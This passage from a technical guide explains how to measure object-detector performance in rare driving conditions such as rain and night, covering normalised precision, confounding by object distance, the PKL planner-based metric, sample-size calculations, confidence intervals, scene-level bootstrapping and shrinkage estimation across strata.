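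Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai met the same problem in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012), when they wanted to compare detection of common and rare object classes. Their solution, normalised precision, replaces the actual number of objects with a constant. For strata with different numbers of frames, it is easiest to write it per frame:

normalised precision = recall × D / (recall × D + false alarms per frame)

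Here D is a reference number of objects per frame, the same for every stratum. With D = 5, both strata in the example have a normalised precision of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. Computing normalised precision at every confidence threshold and taking the area under the resulting precision-recall curve gives a normalised AP.

The formula assumes that false alarms come from the background, as when a model mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian, so a busy road and a quiet one produce about the same number. Other false alarms come from the objects themselves, such as a second box on the same car, and a quiet road produces fewer of those. If the model in the example produced one duplicate box for every ten objects, it would have 100 false alarms by day and 10 at night. Ordinary precision would be 0.89 in both strata. With D set to the daytime density of 10, normalised precision would be 0.89 by day and 0.99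 at night, so the correction would create a difference where none existed. Before choosing between the two measures, a tester should check how many false alarms lie next to a real object.

The choice of D also matters, because a large D makes false alarms count for less. If one model misses more objects and another raises more false alarms, changing D can reverse their ranking, so D should be set before anyone sees the results, as should the list of strata.

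Ordinary precision is still useful. When a planner receives a detection on an empty road at night, 0.44 is the correct probability that the detection is real.

### Nearer and easier objects

Recall depends on which objects a scenario contains, though not on how many. Pang and colleagues noticed that the cars in nuScenes rain scenes were closer to the recording vehicle, and the APs in the ContextualFusion table suggest that other objects differed too. In rain, BEVFusion's AP rises from 88.5 to 90.1 for cars, from 72.7 to 80.3 for buses and from 71.0 to 81.4 for barriers. Rain does not make a barrier easier to see, so the barriers in those scenes were probably easier to begin with. The mAP alone would suggest that rain is harmless, because it rises from 66.8 to 67.5 even though AP for pedestrians falls from 87.4 to 78.6.

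The night results have similar oddities. TransFusion-L's AP for trucks rises from 61.0 over all frames to 81.9 at night, perhaps because there were few trucks and AP from a small sample tends to be too high. Its AP for cars also rises slightly, which fits the finding by Mirza and colleagues that lidar did not get worse in the dark. But its AP for pedestrians falls from 86.5 to 44.0. Darkness alone is unlikely to have caused this drop, because lidar provides its own light. The pedestrians at night may have been farther away or partly hidden, and there may have been few of them.

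The measured effect of rain can depend on which rain scenes are used. On the nuScenes validation set, MonoDIS scored 3% higher in rain than overall. On the test set, Guo and colleagues found that scores fell in rain, from 0.30 to 0.28 for MonoDIS and from 0.65 to 0.56 for Noah. The two MonoDIS results come from different versions of the detector, so the choice of scenes may not explain all of the disagreement.

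The largest effect of this kind in nuScenes involves bicycles, for which PointPillars has an AP of about 1%. When Caesar and colleagues kept only the ground-truth and predicted boxes on roads and sidewalks, the AP rose to 30%. Bicycles elsewhere are mostly parked and partly hidden. If one stratum of a test set had many parked bicycles and another had few, their bicycle APs would differ greatly regardless of the weather.

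To separate the effect of rain from that of easier objects, a tester can compare objects at the same distance. In this made-up example, the model has lower recall in rain at both distances but higher total recall, because most of the cars in the rain scenes are close.

| | Dry: cars | Dry: recall | Rain: cars | Rain: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | 500 | 95% | 800 | 92% |
| 30 m or more | 500 | 65% | 200 | 50% |
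| All cars | 1,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 83.6% |

The remedy is to use the same mix of distances in both conditions. If half of the cars are near and half are far, recall in rain is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 71%, compared with 80% in dry weather, so rain lowers recall by 9 percentage points. Statisticians call this direct standardisation. With the mix of distances from the rain stratum, recall in dry weather would be 89%, and rain would lower it by only 5.4 points. Both answers are correct for their own mix, and they differ because rain lowers recall more at long range. A tester comparing many strata should use one reference mix for all of them.

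Size and occlusion need the same treatment. A child is harder to detect than an adult at the same distance, as is someone half hidden by a parked van compared with someone in the open. Three bins each for distance, size and occlusion make 27 groups per class, which is too many for a small stratum, so the bins have to be coarse. Some groups will still be empty in one of the strata. If the rain stratum has no hidden pedestrians beyond 60 metres, for example, weighting can't produce a score for them, and the comparison has to leave that group out of both strata.

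A tester can calculate recall separately by distance, size or degree of occlusion because these are known for every real object. AP also counts false alarms, which have an estimated distance and size but no degree of occlusion, since there is no real object to be hidden. The tester can therefore calculate AP separately by distance but has to rely on recall when comparing by occlusion.

### Objects that disappear from the test

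Testers should not match objects on properties that the weather changes. For example, rain reduces the number of lidar points on a car, and that number predicts well whether a lidar detector will find the car. Comparing cars that have 20 points in rain with cars that have 20 points in dry weather would therefore hide most of the drop in detection that the test is supposed to measure.

A rule about which objects to include can have the same effect. For AdverseOp3D, a simulated dataset of more than 4,000 samples, Sural and colleagues kept a box only if at least one lidar point fell inside it. This rule makes the test easier in bad weather. *BEVFusion: A Simple and Robust LiDAR-Camera Fusion Framework* (2022), which presents a separate detector with the same name, notes that some common objects reflect too little light on rainy days for lidar to detect. Suppose a model finds 70 of 100 distant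 cars in dry weather. In rain, 40 of the cars return no points and are excluded from the test, and the model finds 42 of the other 60. Its measured recall is 70% in both conditions, although it found only 42 of the 100 cars in rain.

That second *BEVFusion* paper counts such objects in a test that switches off every camera except the front one and scores several detectors in all directions. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, fell from an mAP of 34.9 to 3.3. TransFusion, which also uses lidar, fell from 66.9 to 64.4. Counting only objects visible to the front camera would have missed most of DETR3D's failure.

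In a test divided by scenario, the ground truth should therefore include every object that could matter to the car and is within a set distance, even if no sensor registered it in a given frame.

### Confidence thresholds

A fixed confidence cut-off can change AP in one stratum but not in another. For example, a model might find all ten cars in both a day stratum and a night stratum, with no false alarms. Its confidences are all above 0.6 by day, but five of them are between 0.3 and 0.5 at night. If the scoring program uses every detection, AP is 1.00 in both strata. If it first discards detections below 0.5, as Gohari and colleagues did, night AP drops to 0.50 while day AP stays at 1.00.

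The AP of 1.00 shows that the model can still tell cars from the background in the dark. The AP of 0.50 shows that a robotaxi that ignores detections with confidence below 0.5 would miss half of the cars. Developers who see only the second score may collect thousands of night images to fix a problem that a lower threshold would solve, while those who see only the first won't notice the problem.

It is best to calculate AP from all detections, then report the miss rate and the false alarms per frame at the threshold the car actually uses. Here is what that might look like for pedestrians in the robotaxi company's test:

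| | Dry day | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 1,000 | 300 |
| Pedestrians | 4,000 | 300 |
| Detected | 3,600 | 210 |
| False alarms | 200 | 60 |
| Precision | 95% | 78% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |
| False alarms per frame | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model reports exactly as many phantom pedestrians per frame on rainy nights, although the fall in precision from 95% to 78% suggests an increase. The deterioration is entirely in the misses, which have tripled, so the company now knows to work on reducing them.

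The miss rate and false alarms per frame don't depend on density the way precision does, and an absent class has no miss rate. But the miss rate still needs the correction for distance, size and occlusion. Both measures also describe a single threshold, so they can't show whether a different one would be better, though AP can help with that.

The 10% cut-off in nuScenes can also exaggerate a decline. If a class's highest recall falls from 12% to 9% in fog, its AP drops to zero, even though the model is only slightly worse. A tester who sees a zero in a difficult stratum should check the recall before concluding that the model detects nothing there.

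Choosing the best threshold separately for each stratum is unfair unless the car can do the same on the road. A car might, for example, lower its threshold after dark using the sensor that switches on its headlights, in which case the test should use that sensor's reading. The problem is greater for ContextualFusion, because its detector takes "night" and "rain" as inputs. Sural and colleagues suggest that a car could get these from its headlight and wiper sensors or from a weather service. In their nuScenes test, they took them from the dataset's annotations, so the tags that defined the night stratum also supplied the detector's "night" input. Its score of 73.0 therefore depends on perfect information, and the test does not show how it would do in a dark tunnel at noon with the input set to "day".

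Counting missed frames doesn't show how long each miss lasts. A model that misses a pedestrian in every third frame has the same miss rate as one that misses her for the first two of the six seconds she is in view, but the second model is far more dangerous. For their tracking task, Caesar and colleagues therefore measure the time from an object's appearance to its first detection, and the longest gap in which the system loses it. The same tracking method took 4.6 seconds on average to pick up an object with PointPillars' detections and 1.4 seconds with MonoDIS's, although PointPillars had the slightly better overall tracking score. Both measures are suitable for comparing strata if objects stay in view for about the same time in each. An object that the system never detects counts as missed for its whole time in view, so longer sightings can make a stratum look worse.

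### Scores from a planner

All these measures treat a missed car in the robotaxi's path and a missed car parked behind it as equally serious. Planner-based measures are designed to account for the difference. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed one in 2020, PKL, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A neural network trained on human driving receives the detected boxes and a map, and predicts where the robotaxi will go. PKL measures how far that prediction departs from the reference route. Lower scores are better, and a missed car that would not have affected the route barely raises the score.

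Guo, Philion, Fidler and colleagues calculated PKL for submissions to the nuScenes detection challenge. The table shows mAP and the median PKL over frames. MEGVII and Noah use lidar, and MonoDIS uses cameras.

| Detector | PKL, all frames | PKL, rain | PKL, night | mAP, all frames | mAP, rain | mAP, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGVII | 0.77 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| MonoDIS | 1.79 | 2.52 | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
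| Noah | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Both measures get worse in rain. At night, mAP falls steeply, from 0.30 to 0.08 for MonoDIS, but PKL improves for all three detectors. Part of the fall in mAP may come from absent classes, which Guo and colleagues mention elsewhere as a source of noise. They suggest that PKL improves because there are fewer objects at night, particularly pedestrians, which makes planning simpler. Their other results support this. Noah's PKL is 0.12 in frames with up to ten objects and 1.28 in frames with 41 to 50. Noah's PKL is also low, at 0.14, when the car is stationary, since there is hardly anything to plan.

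PKL has the same weakness as AP, but in the opposite direction. An empty road lowers AP and improves PKL, and neither change shows whether the model's perception is worse in the dark. A robotaxi company that relied on PKL might mistake the effect of emptier roads at night for better perception.

The median makes this worse because it depends on the middle frame and doesn't reflect how bad the worst ones are. If a model missed the only pedestrian in 5% of the night frames, the median would hardly change. Guo and colleagues chose it to limit the influence of outliers, but outliers are the frames that matter in a safety test. The share of frames with a PKL above some limit would be more useful.

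PKL also ignores confidence scores, so somebody has to choose a threshold first. Guo and colleagues used the one with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They then varied the threshold for cars alone. At 0.2, MEGVII had a better PKL than Noah, 0.85 to 0.93. At 0.5, Noah's was much better, 0.64 to MEGVII's 0.90. More errors do not always give a worse score. When the team placed ten imaginary cars in a circle three metres from the vehicle, PKL was 216.7, but with thirty it fell to 179.1. They suspect that the planner tries to find a way through a few cars but stays put when there are many.

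At intersections, which make up 30% of the frames, PKL got worse for all three detectors while mAP hardly changed. This counts in PKL's favor, because perception errors are probably more dangerous at intersections. PKL also ranks good detectors differently from mAP. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.93 over all submissions, but 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45. That could mean PKL measures something important that mAP misses, or that it depends on the peculiarities of one planner. For example, the planner has no information about whether the car is going to turn left or right, so some of its deviations have nothing to do with perception.

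A tester can make PKL more comparable across strata by also running the planner with no detections and dividing the model's PKL by the result. On the nuScenes validation set, the mean PKL with no detections is about 55. If it were 60 by day and 20 at night, and the model's detections gave 1.2 by day and 1.0 at night, the model would look slightly better at night. But its PKL would be 2% of the no-detection value by day and 5% at night, so by this relative measure the model would do worse at night.

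## How many examples a rare scenario needs

The robotaxi company can now compare its score for rainy nights with its score for dry afternoons, but a different set of rainy nights would have given a different score. The size of the difference depends on how many objects the stratum contains and whether they are independent, meaning that the model finding one object doesn't change the probability that it finds another. Objects in video are rarely independent, but assuming they are makes the calculation simplest and gives the minimum number of objects needed in real recordings.

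### Tests with no misses

Suppose the model misses a share p of the objects in a scenario. The chance that it finds all of n independent objects is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 299, that chance is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A tester who sees no misses in 299 objects can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. For any other limit p, the number of objects is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

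If a model misses none of n objects, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A limit of 0.1% at the same confidence requires 2,995 objects with no misses.

Good models often fail such a test. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of finding all 299 objects. Even a model that misses one object in a thousand fails a quarter of the time. The tester can allow a few misses if the sample is larger. Testing against the same 1% limit takes 473 objects with one miss allowed, 628 with two and 773 with three. The model with a 0.5% miss rate passes the 773-object test about 46% of the time.

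This test suits encounters better than single frames, because a detector that misses 10% of the objects in single frames will almost certainly fail. The tester can count each pedestrian the car approaches as one encounter, so the 299 objects are 299 different pedestrians. An encounter is a miss if the model has not detected the pedestrian by the point where the car has to brake.

### Margins and differences

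Most strata will contain some misses, and the tester then wants to know how precise the measured recall is. For a recall r measured on n independent objects, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). About 95% of measured values fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. To get a margin of d in either direction, the tester needs

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

For a recall near 0.90 and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 objects. A margin of 2 points requires 865. A recall closer to 0.5 requires more objects, because r(1 − r) is largest there. For a recall near 0.60, a margin of 5 points requires 369 objects, so a tester who suspects that a model does badly in a scenario should base the sample size on the lower recall.

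El Jurdi and Colliot (2022) report in *How precise are performance estimates for typical medical image segmentation tasks?* that, for image classifiers that are right more than 90% of the time, 10,000 test cases give a confidence interval about 1.2 percentage points wide from end to end. The formula gives the same width for an accuracy of 90%.

Telling two scenarios apart takes more data than measuring one, because both recalls are uncertain. With n objects in each group, the standard error of the difference is

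√( (r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)) / n )

A difference counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The tester also wants a good chance of detecting a real difference, and a common target is 80%, called 80% power. That requires the true difference to be another 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

n per group = 2.80² × (r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)) / (r₁ − r₂)²

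Telling 0.90 from 0.85 requires about 680 objects in each group. The last column of the table shows how many frames the company would have to draw at random to get the required number of objects from a condition that makes up 1.6% of frames, assuming one suitable object per frame.

| What the tester wants to know | Independent objects | Frames drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 1%, no misses allowed | 299 | 18,700 |
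| Miss rate below 1%, two misses allowed | 628 | 39,300 |
| Miss rate below 0.1%, no misses allowed | 2,995 | 187,200 |
| Recall near 0.90, within 5 points | 139 | 8,700 |
| Recall near 0.90, within 2 points | 865 | 54,100 |
| Recall near 0.60, within 5 points | 369 | 23,100 |
| 0.90 or 0.80? | 197 per group | 12,300 |
| 0.90 or 0.85? | 683 per group | 42,700 |
| 0.90 or 0.88? | 3,839 per group | 239,900 |

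The frame counts are averages. A random draw of 18,700 frames has roughly an even chance of containing fewer than 299 from the rare condition, and being 95% sure of getting at least 299 takes about 20,500 frames. Targeted drives avoid nearly all of this labelling.

The two groups in a comparison don't have to be the same size. If the company has 10,000 objects from dry afternoons, it needs about 412 from rainy nights instead of 683 to tell 0.90 from 0.85. Beyond that, more dry data hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rainy nights. These figures apply when the two groups contain different objects, and comparing two versions of a model on the same objects usually takes fewer.

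A small sample is enough to detect a severe failure. Telling a recall of 0.90 from one of 0.60 takes only about 30 objects per group, so a rain sample of that size can reveal that a model misses most objects, though it can't show that another model performs well there.

### Intervals for small strata

The margin above comes from the Wald interval, which is the measured recall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works well with hundreds of objects but badly with twenty, because it calculates the standard error as if the measured recall were the true recall. If the model finds 10 objects out of 10, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

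The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true recalls are compatible with the result, using the standard error that each of those recalls would imply. Its limits are

( r + z²/2n ± z × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. It excludes any value for the true recall that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as low.

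| Objects found | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 68% to 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% | 82% to 95% |

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of tests. For 20 independent objects and a true recall of 0.90, the binomial distribution implies that the Wald interval contains 0.90 in 87.6% of tests, the Wilson interval in 95.7% and the exact interval in 98.9%. Almost all of the Wald interval's failures come from the 12% of tests in which the model finds every object.

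The Wilson interval is a good default for recall. The exact interval is wider than necessary, but its coverage never falls below 95%, so it is safer when a model's approval depends on the lower limit. The rule of three is a one-sided version of the exact interval. The two-sided version puts the upper limit on the miss rate after zero misses at about 3.7/n, so a report has to state which version it uses.

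### Frames from the same scene

All these numbers assume independent objects. But if a model misses a parked van in one frame, it will probably miss the same van half a second later. The 602 night frames that Pang and colleagues count in the nuScenes validation set come from just 15 scenes, an average of 40 frames each. To find out how much information the frames carry, suppose the tester records one result per frame, such as whether the model found the nearest car. Let σ² be the variance of that result and ρ the correlation between two frames from the same scene. The variance of the average over m frames includes m single-frame terms and m(m − 1) terms for pairs:

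variance of the average = (m × σ² + m(m − 1) × ρσ²) / m² = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent frames would have a variance of σ²/m. The remaining factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of frames divided by the design effect. The next table shows it for the 602 night frames, with margins for a recall near 0.90.

| Correlation within a scene | Design effect | Effective frames | Margin |
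|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 602 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 123 | ±5.3 points |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 47 | ±8.6 points |
| 1 | 40.1 | 15 | ±15.2 points |

Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts the effective sample size by four fifths. The rain data are also affected. Their 1,088 frames come from only 27 scenes, and if the correlation is 0.3, they carry about as much information as 85 independent frames.

Labelling more frames from the same scenes barely helps. If annotators labelled ten frames per second instead of two, the 15 night scenes would yield about 3,000 frames, but at a correlation of 0.3 the effective number would rise only from 47 to 49. The effective number can never exceed the number of scenes divided by the correlation, which is 15/0.3 = 50. Adding 15 new scenes would double it. With 40 frames per scene, achieving a margin of 5 points requires 18 scenes if the correlation is 0.1 and 45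 if it is 0.3.

A tester can estimate the correlation between frames in the same scene from how much the results vary between scenes. Suppose 15 scenes of 40 frames each have an average recall of 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between scenes. The variance of the overall average is then 0.16²/15 = 0.00171, compared with 0.9 × 0.1/600 = 0.00015 if all the frames were independent. The ratio, 11.4, is the design effect, and the correlation is (11.4 − 1)/39, or about 0.27. With so few scenes, this estimate is rough.

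The correlation also depends on what varies between scenes. The rain images from the Virginia test track, described earlier, all show the same sedan and the same dummy in a poncho. We can use them to measure how detection changes with distance, but not how it differs between pedestrians, because the sample includes only one.

### Resampling whole scenes

The bootstrap is another way to account for correlated frames, and it needs no estimate of the correlation. It imitates the collection of new test sets by drawing from the existing one. El Jurdi and Colliot use the ordinary version for single cases. For video, the units have to be whole scenes:

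1. From the 15 night scenes, draw 15 at random with replacement, so that some scenes appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every frame of each scene drawn, and calculate the recall.
3. Repeat this some 10,000 times and sort the results.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% as the ends of the interval.

Resampling whole scenes keeps similar frames together, so the spread between resamples reflects the differences between scenes. Resampling single frames instead would treat the 602 frames as independent and again give a margin of about 2.4 points.

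If several scenes come from the same evening, the tester should resample whole drives, or whole patients in medical imaging.

The bootstrap interval is too narrow when there are few units. With 15 scenes of equal size, resampling gives a variance that is on average 14/15 of the correct value. It also ignores the uncertainty in estimating the variance from so few scenes, which the usual correction handles by replacing 1.96 with 2.14. Together, these effects make the interval about 12% too narrow. With five scenes, the tester should probably list the five recalls without an interval.

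A bootstrap interval also covers only one source of uncertainty. As *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out, it reflects the variability of the test data but assumes that the system under test is exactly the one that will go into use. Other studies often report only the variation between training runs. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), a study of how well detectors find people with lighter and darker skin, trained each model ten times and reports the standard deviation of the results. The paper warns that this standard deviation measures randomness in training and is not a confidence interval for sampling error. Ten training runs can get similar scores on the same 15 scenes, and all of those scores can still be misleading about performance on other nights.

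### Average precision in small samples

Recall is a share of objects, so its standard error can be calculated with a short formula. AP has no such formula, because the precision at each correct detection depends on every detection ranked above it. The usual solution is to bootstrap AP by drawing scenes at random with replacement and recalculating the whole precision-recall curve each time. The scoring program has to treat a repeated scene as a separate set of images. Otherwise, it would match two copies of a detection to one object and count the second as a false alarm.

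Rare classes cause trouble in resampling. If all the bicycles in the night stratum are in one of the 15 scenes, (14/15)¹⁵, or about 36%, of resamples will leave out that scene and have no AP for bicycles. The mAP then jumps up or down depending on how the program handles absent classes. In such a case it is better to drop the class from the mean and report its raw counts.

AP from a small sample also tends to be too high. The precision at each correct detection includes that detection, which raises the score more when there are few others. Suppose a model ranks equal numbers of real cars and false alarms at random. In a large sample, its AP is 0.50. With one car and one false alarm, the car is equally likely to come first, with a precision of 1, or second, with a precision of 1/2, so the average AP is 0.75. With two of each, it is 0.68. Interpolation raises these values further.

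*LVIS* (2019), which introduces a dataset with many object categories, shows this bias in a simulated classification problem and in real detectors. On random subsets of COCO's validation images, the AP of three categories tended to fall as the subset grew, most strongly for rare categories. The paper also tested one trained detector on subsets of the LVIS test set, averaging over 30 random subsets of each size. All the detectors it compared had lower AP on the larger test set than on the smaller validation set, but their ranking stayed the same. A small stratum can therefore still rank models fairly if all of them are scored on the same images.

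*Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) reports a related effect from an artificial test in which the detector produced duplicate boxes. The mAP was higher on the first 100 images of COCO, which the paper attributes to COCO's 101 fixed recall levels. The same pattern can appear without fixed levels. If every object has one correct box followed directly by a duplicate, the exact AP is 1.00 for one object, 0.61 for ten and 0.52 for a hundred, although the detector behaves identically each time. A test like this shows a weakness of the score but gives little indication of how large the bias is for a real detector.

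The bias inflates AP most in the rare strata, because they have the fewest objects, and this can hide a decline at night. For a fairer comparison, the tester can cut the common stratum down to the size of the rare one. The company would draw 15 dry-day scenes that together contain about as many cars as the night scenes, calculate the AP, repeat this many times, and compare the average with the night AP. Both figures are then inflated by roughly the same amount.

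### Confidence intervals in medical imaging

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how well different intervals work on realistic data. They used results from 19 trained models for each of 24 tasks, giving 456 combinations of model and task. In 12 of the tasks, the model outlines an organ or tumour (segmentation), and in the other 12 it assigns an image to a class.

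The true performance of a real model is unknown, so nobody can check directly whether an interval contains it. The team fitted a smooth distribution to each model's results and treated that distribution as the truth. From each distribution they drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each size, calculated an interval for each set, and counted how many intervals contained the true value. The test sets had 10 to 250 cases, or up to 5,000 for some classification scores.

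For accuracy, which is a simple proportion like recall, they compared three kinds of bootstrap with the Wald, Wilson, Agresti–Coull (a close relative of Wilson) and exact intervals. With ten cases, median coverage was close to 95% for the Wilson interval, 91% for the percentile bootstrap described above, and 88% for a more elaborate bootstrap called BCa. The Wald interval did poorly and the exact one was too cautious, as in the calculation for 20 objects. Above 25 cases, the choice between Wilson and the bootstraps hardly mattered.

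The number of cases needed varied from a few dozen to several thousand:

| Target | Score | Cases needed, typically |
|---|---|---|
| Interval 10 points wide | segmentation scores | about 50 |
| Interval 10 points wide | classification scores | about 250 |
| Interval 5 points wide | mean Dice (overlap of outlines) | about 250 |
| Interval 5 points wide | balanced accuracy | about 1,000 |
| Coverage of about 94% | accuracy | about 50 |
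| Coverage of about 94% | balanced accuracy | about 150 |

The figure of 250 cases for classification matches the formula for a proportion, which gives 246 at an accuracy of 0.80. Segmentation needs fewer cases because each image gets a graded score instead of being marked right or wrong. El Jurdi and Colliot found the same with one model that outlined the hippocampus in brain scans. Its average Dice score on 110 scans was 80.7 out of 100, with an interval 4 points wide, while a classifier needs about 1,000 cases for that width. Counting hits and misses in a driving test is closer to classification. A graded score for each object, such as overlap multiplied by confidence, could make better use of a small stratum, though it measures something different from recall.

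Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the recalls of all classes. It needs more data than plain accuracy because the smallest class can dominate its uncertainty. With 50 test examples, percentile bootstrap confidence intervals for balanced accuracy had poor coverage in 23 settings, 18 of which involved datasets with classes of unequal size. mAP also gives common and rare classes equal weight.

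For AP averaged over classes, the percentile and BCa intervals contained the true value too rarely and improved only slowly with more data. The "basic" bootstrap, the worst method almost everywhere else, did better. It reflects the percentile interval around the measured value. If the measured AP is 0.60 and the resamples run from 0.54 to 0.74, the percentile interval is 0.54 to 0.74 and the basic one is 0.46 to 0.66. Reflection helps if both the measured AP and the resampled ones are too high. André and colleagues suggest this as a plausible explanation, but add that it doesn't explain why AP pooled over classes had no such problem. They studied AP only for classification, so whether the basic bootstrap is better for detectors remains an open question.

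BCa's coverage for a median got worse as the sample grew. SciPy, a widely used Python library, uses BCa by default, so a tester who wants an interval for a median, such as the median PKL in the planner-based scores, has to switch to the percentile method manually.

The study assumed independent cases throughout. According to the paper, the intervals will generally be too narrow if the data include several images of one patient. The study also measured coverage against fitted distributions, although the main findings held when the team changed the fitting method.

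Many published results come from samples too small for any of these methods to give a narrow interval. El Jurdi and Colliot reviewed 51 papers on 3D image segmentation from one leading journal in 2022. The median independent test set had 21 cases. In their own data, samples of 20 gave intervals almost 9 points wide. Only three of the papers reported a confidence interval or a standard error.

### Merging strata

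Sometimes a team can't collect enough data in time, because the right weather didn't occur or the condition occurs only twice a year. The simplest response is to merge the stratum that has too few examples with a similar one. The company could combine rainy nights on the highway with rainy nights on main roads.

Merging two strata makes the recall estimate more precise but may also shift it. Suppose each stratum has 40 independent objects, and the true recalls are 0.88 and 0.90. The standard error is 5.1 points for the first stratum alone and 3.5 points for the merged stratum. The merged recall is only one point from the first stratum's true value, so merging is worthwhile. If the true recalls are instead 0.60 and 0.90, the merged stratum has a standard error of 4.5 points around a recall of 0.75, which is 15 points off for both strata. With only 40 objects per stratum, the tester can't tell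 with much certainty which case applies, and has to rely on physical reasons. The best candidates for merging are strata that differ in an attribute with no obvious effect on the sensor.

The rule for merging strata belongs in the list of them that the tester fixes before seeing any results. For example, the tester could merge any stratum with fewer than 139 effective objects into a neighbour named in that list.

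A broad group can support a conclusion when a narrower group within it has too few examples. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care across 158 patient subgroups, fixed in advance. Each subgroup received an index that rises with the death rate and with the disagreement between the models. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest index, 0.307, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Cardiac patients of all ages had an index of 0.193, the only result that was both statistically distinguishable and based on enough patients. Small groups often top such rankings because their estimates vary the most. Small samples also inflated detection rates in Adu Bonsu's simulations.

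### Borrowing strength across strata

A tester can also merge strata partially, by moving each stratum's estimate part of the way toward a value based on the other strata. The estimate moves a long way if the stratum has little data and hardly at all if it has plenty. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind for measuring a model's performance in small demographic groups. The method also suits a test set divided by weather and light.

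SureMap treats each group's true error rate as a sum of effects. For the robotaxi company, these would be a general level, an effect of rain, an effect of darkness, and an extra effect that occurs only when the two combine. The method assumes each kind of effect follows a normal distribution around zero and estimates how widely each varies. The estimate for rainy nights can then also use data from rainy days, which give information about the effect of rain, and from dry nights, which give information about the effect of darkness.

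The method sets these variances with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, the "SURE" in its name. It estimates the average squared error of a set of adjusted estimates without using the true values, so the tester doesn't have to split an already small sample. It requires only each group's average, its number of examples and a shared estimate of the variance per example.

A simplified version shows what happens to one stratum. If the other strata predict a certain recall for rainy nights, the adjusted estimate is

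w × measured recall + (1 − w) × predicted recall, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is how far a combination typically departs from the prediction, and σ² is the variance per object. Suppose recall is 0.92 on dry days, 0.88 on rainy days and 0.85 on dry nights. Rain lowers recall by 4 points and darkness by 7, so the prediction for rainy nights is 0.81. With τ = 0.05, σ² = 0.10 and 20 objects, w is one third. If the model finds 14 of the 20 objects, the adjusted recall is 0.77, which is probably closer to the true recall than the measured 0.70.

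Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by drawing small samples from large datasets and comparing its estimates with the values from the full datasets. On hospital records and census data, it was clearly more accurate than every competing method, with the largest gains in the smallest groups. On speech recognition, it was about as accurate as an older shrinkage method. Most of the benefit came from the overall level and the effects of single attributes.

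A second version also uses data from other users of the same model. The team trained a model on California data to predict incomes and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, the second version had roughly half the error of the plain group averages in a typical state and was more accurate in all but two. Data from even one other user helped. A robotaxi company that runs the same detector in several cities could share results among them this way, although the study did not include object detection.

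The method assumes that recall in each stratum is close to the value predicted from the sum of effects. That is reasonable for many conditions but wrong for the failures that a scenario test most needs to find. Suppose the model finds only 8 of the 20 objects because headlights reflect off the wet road, a problem no other stratum has. The prediction is still 0.81, and the adjusted recall is 0.67. This is above the range supported by the stratum's own data, since the exact interval for 8 out of 20 is 0.19 to 0.64. SureMap would increase τ if many combinations departed from their predictions, but a single one has little influence on it.

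Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased towards understating differences between groups, and they call for confidence intervals. Its other assumptions matter less for recall. It uses one variance for all groups, although the variance per object is 0.09 at a recall of 0.90 and 0.25 at 0.50. The tester should also enter effective sample sizes instead of frame counts, or the method will give too much weight to results from the rare strata.

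An adjusted estimate is therefore useful for deciding where to record next, but a safety report should give the raw count, 8 out of 20, next to it.

### Reporting only a bound

When a small stratum can't sensibly be merged with others and there is no comparable one to borrow data from, the tester can still state which recall values the data rule out. A model that finds 27 of 30 independent objects has a measured recall of 90%, but the one-sided 95% exact bound supports only the claim that its recall is above 76%. If the model finds all 30, the bound supports a claim of recall above 90%.

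When frames are correlated, it is safer to count scenes. The 850 nuScenes scenes that Boschmann and Söffker used include 16 from rainy nights. If a detector missed no pedestrian in those 16, the share of rainy-night scenes with a missed pedestrian could still be as high as 17%, assuming the scenes are independent. That upper bound rises to 26% with only ten scenes, all without a miss, and to 100% with no scenes.

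## Weighting the scenarios and deciding whether the model passes

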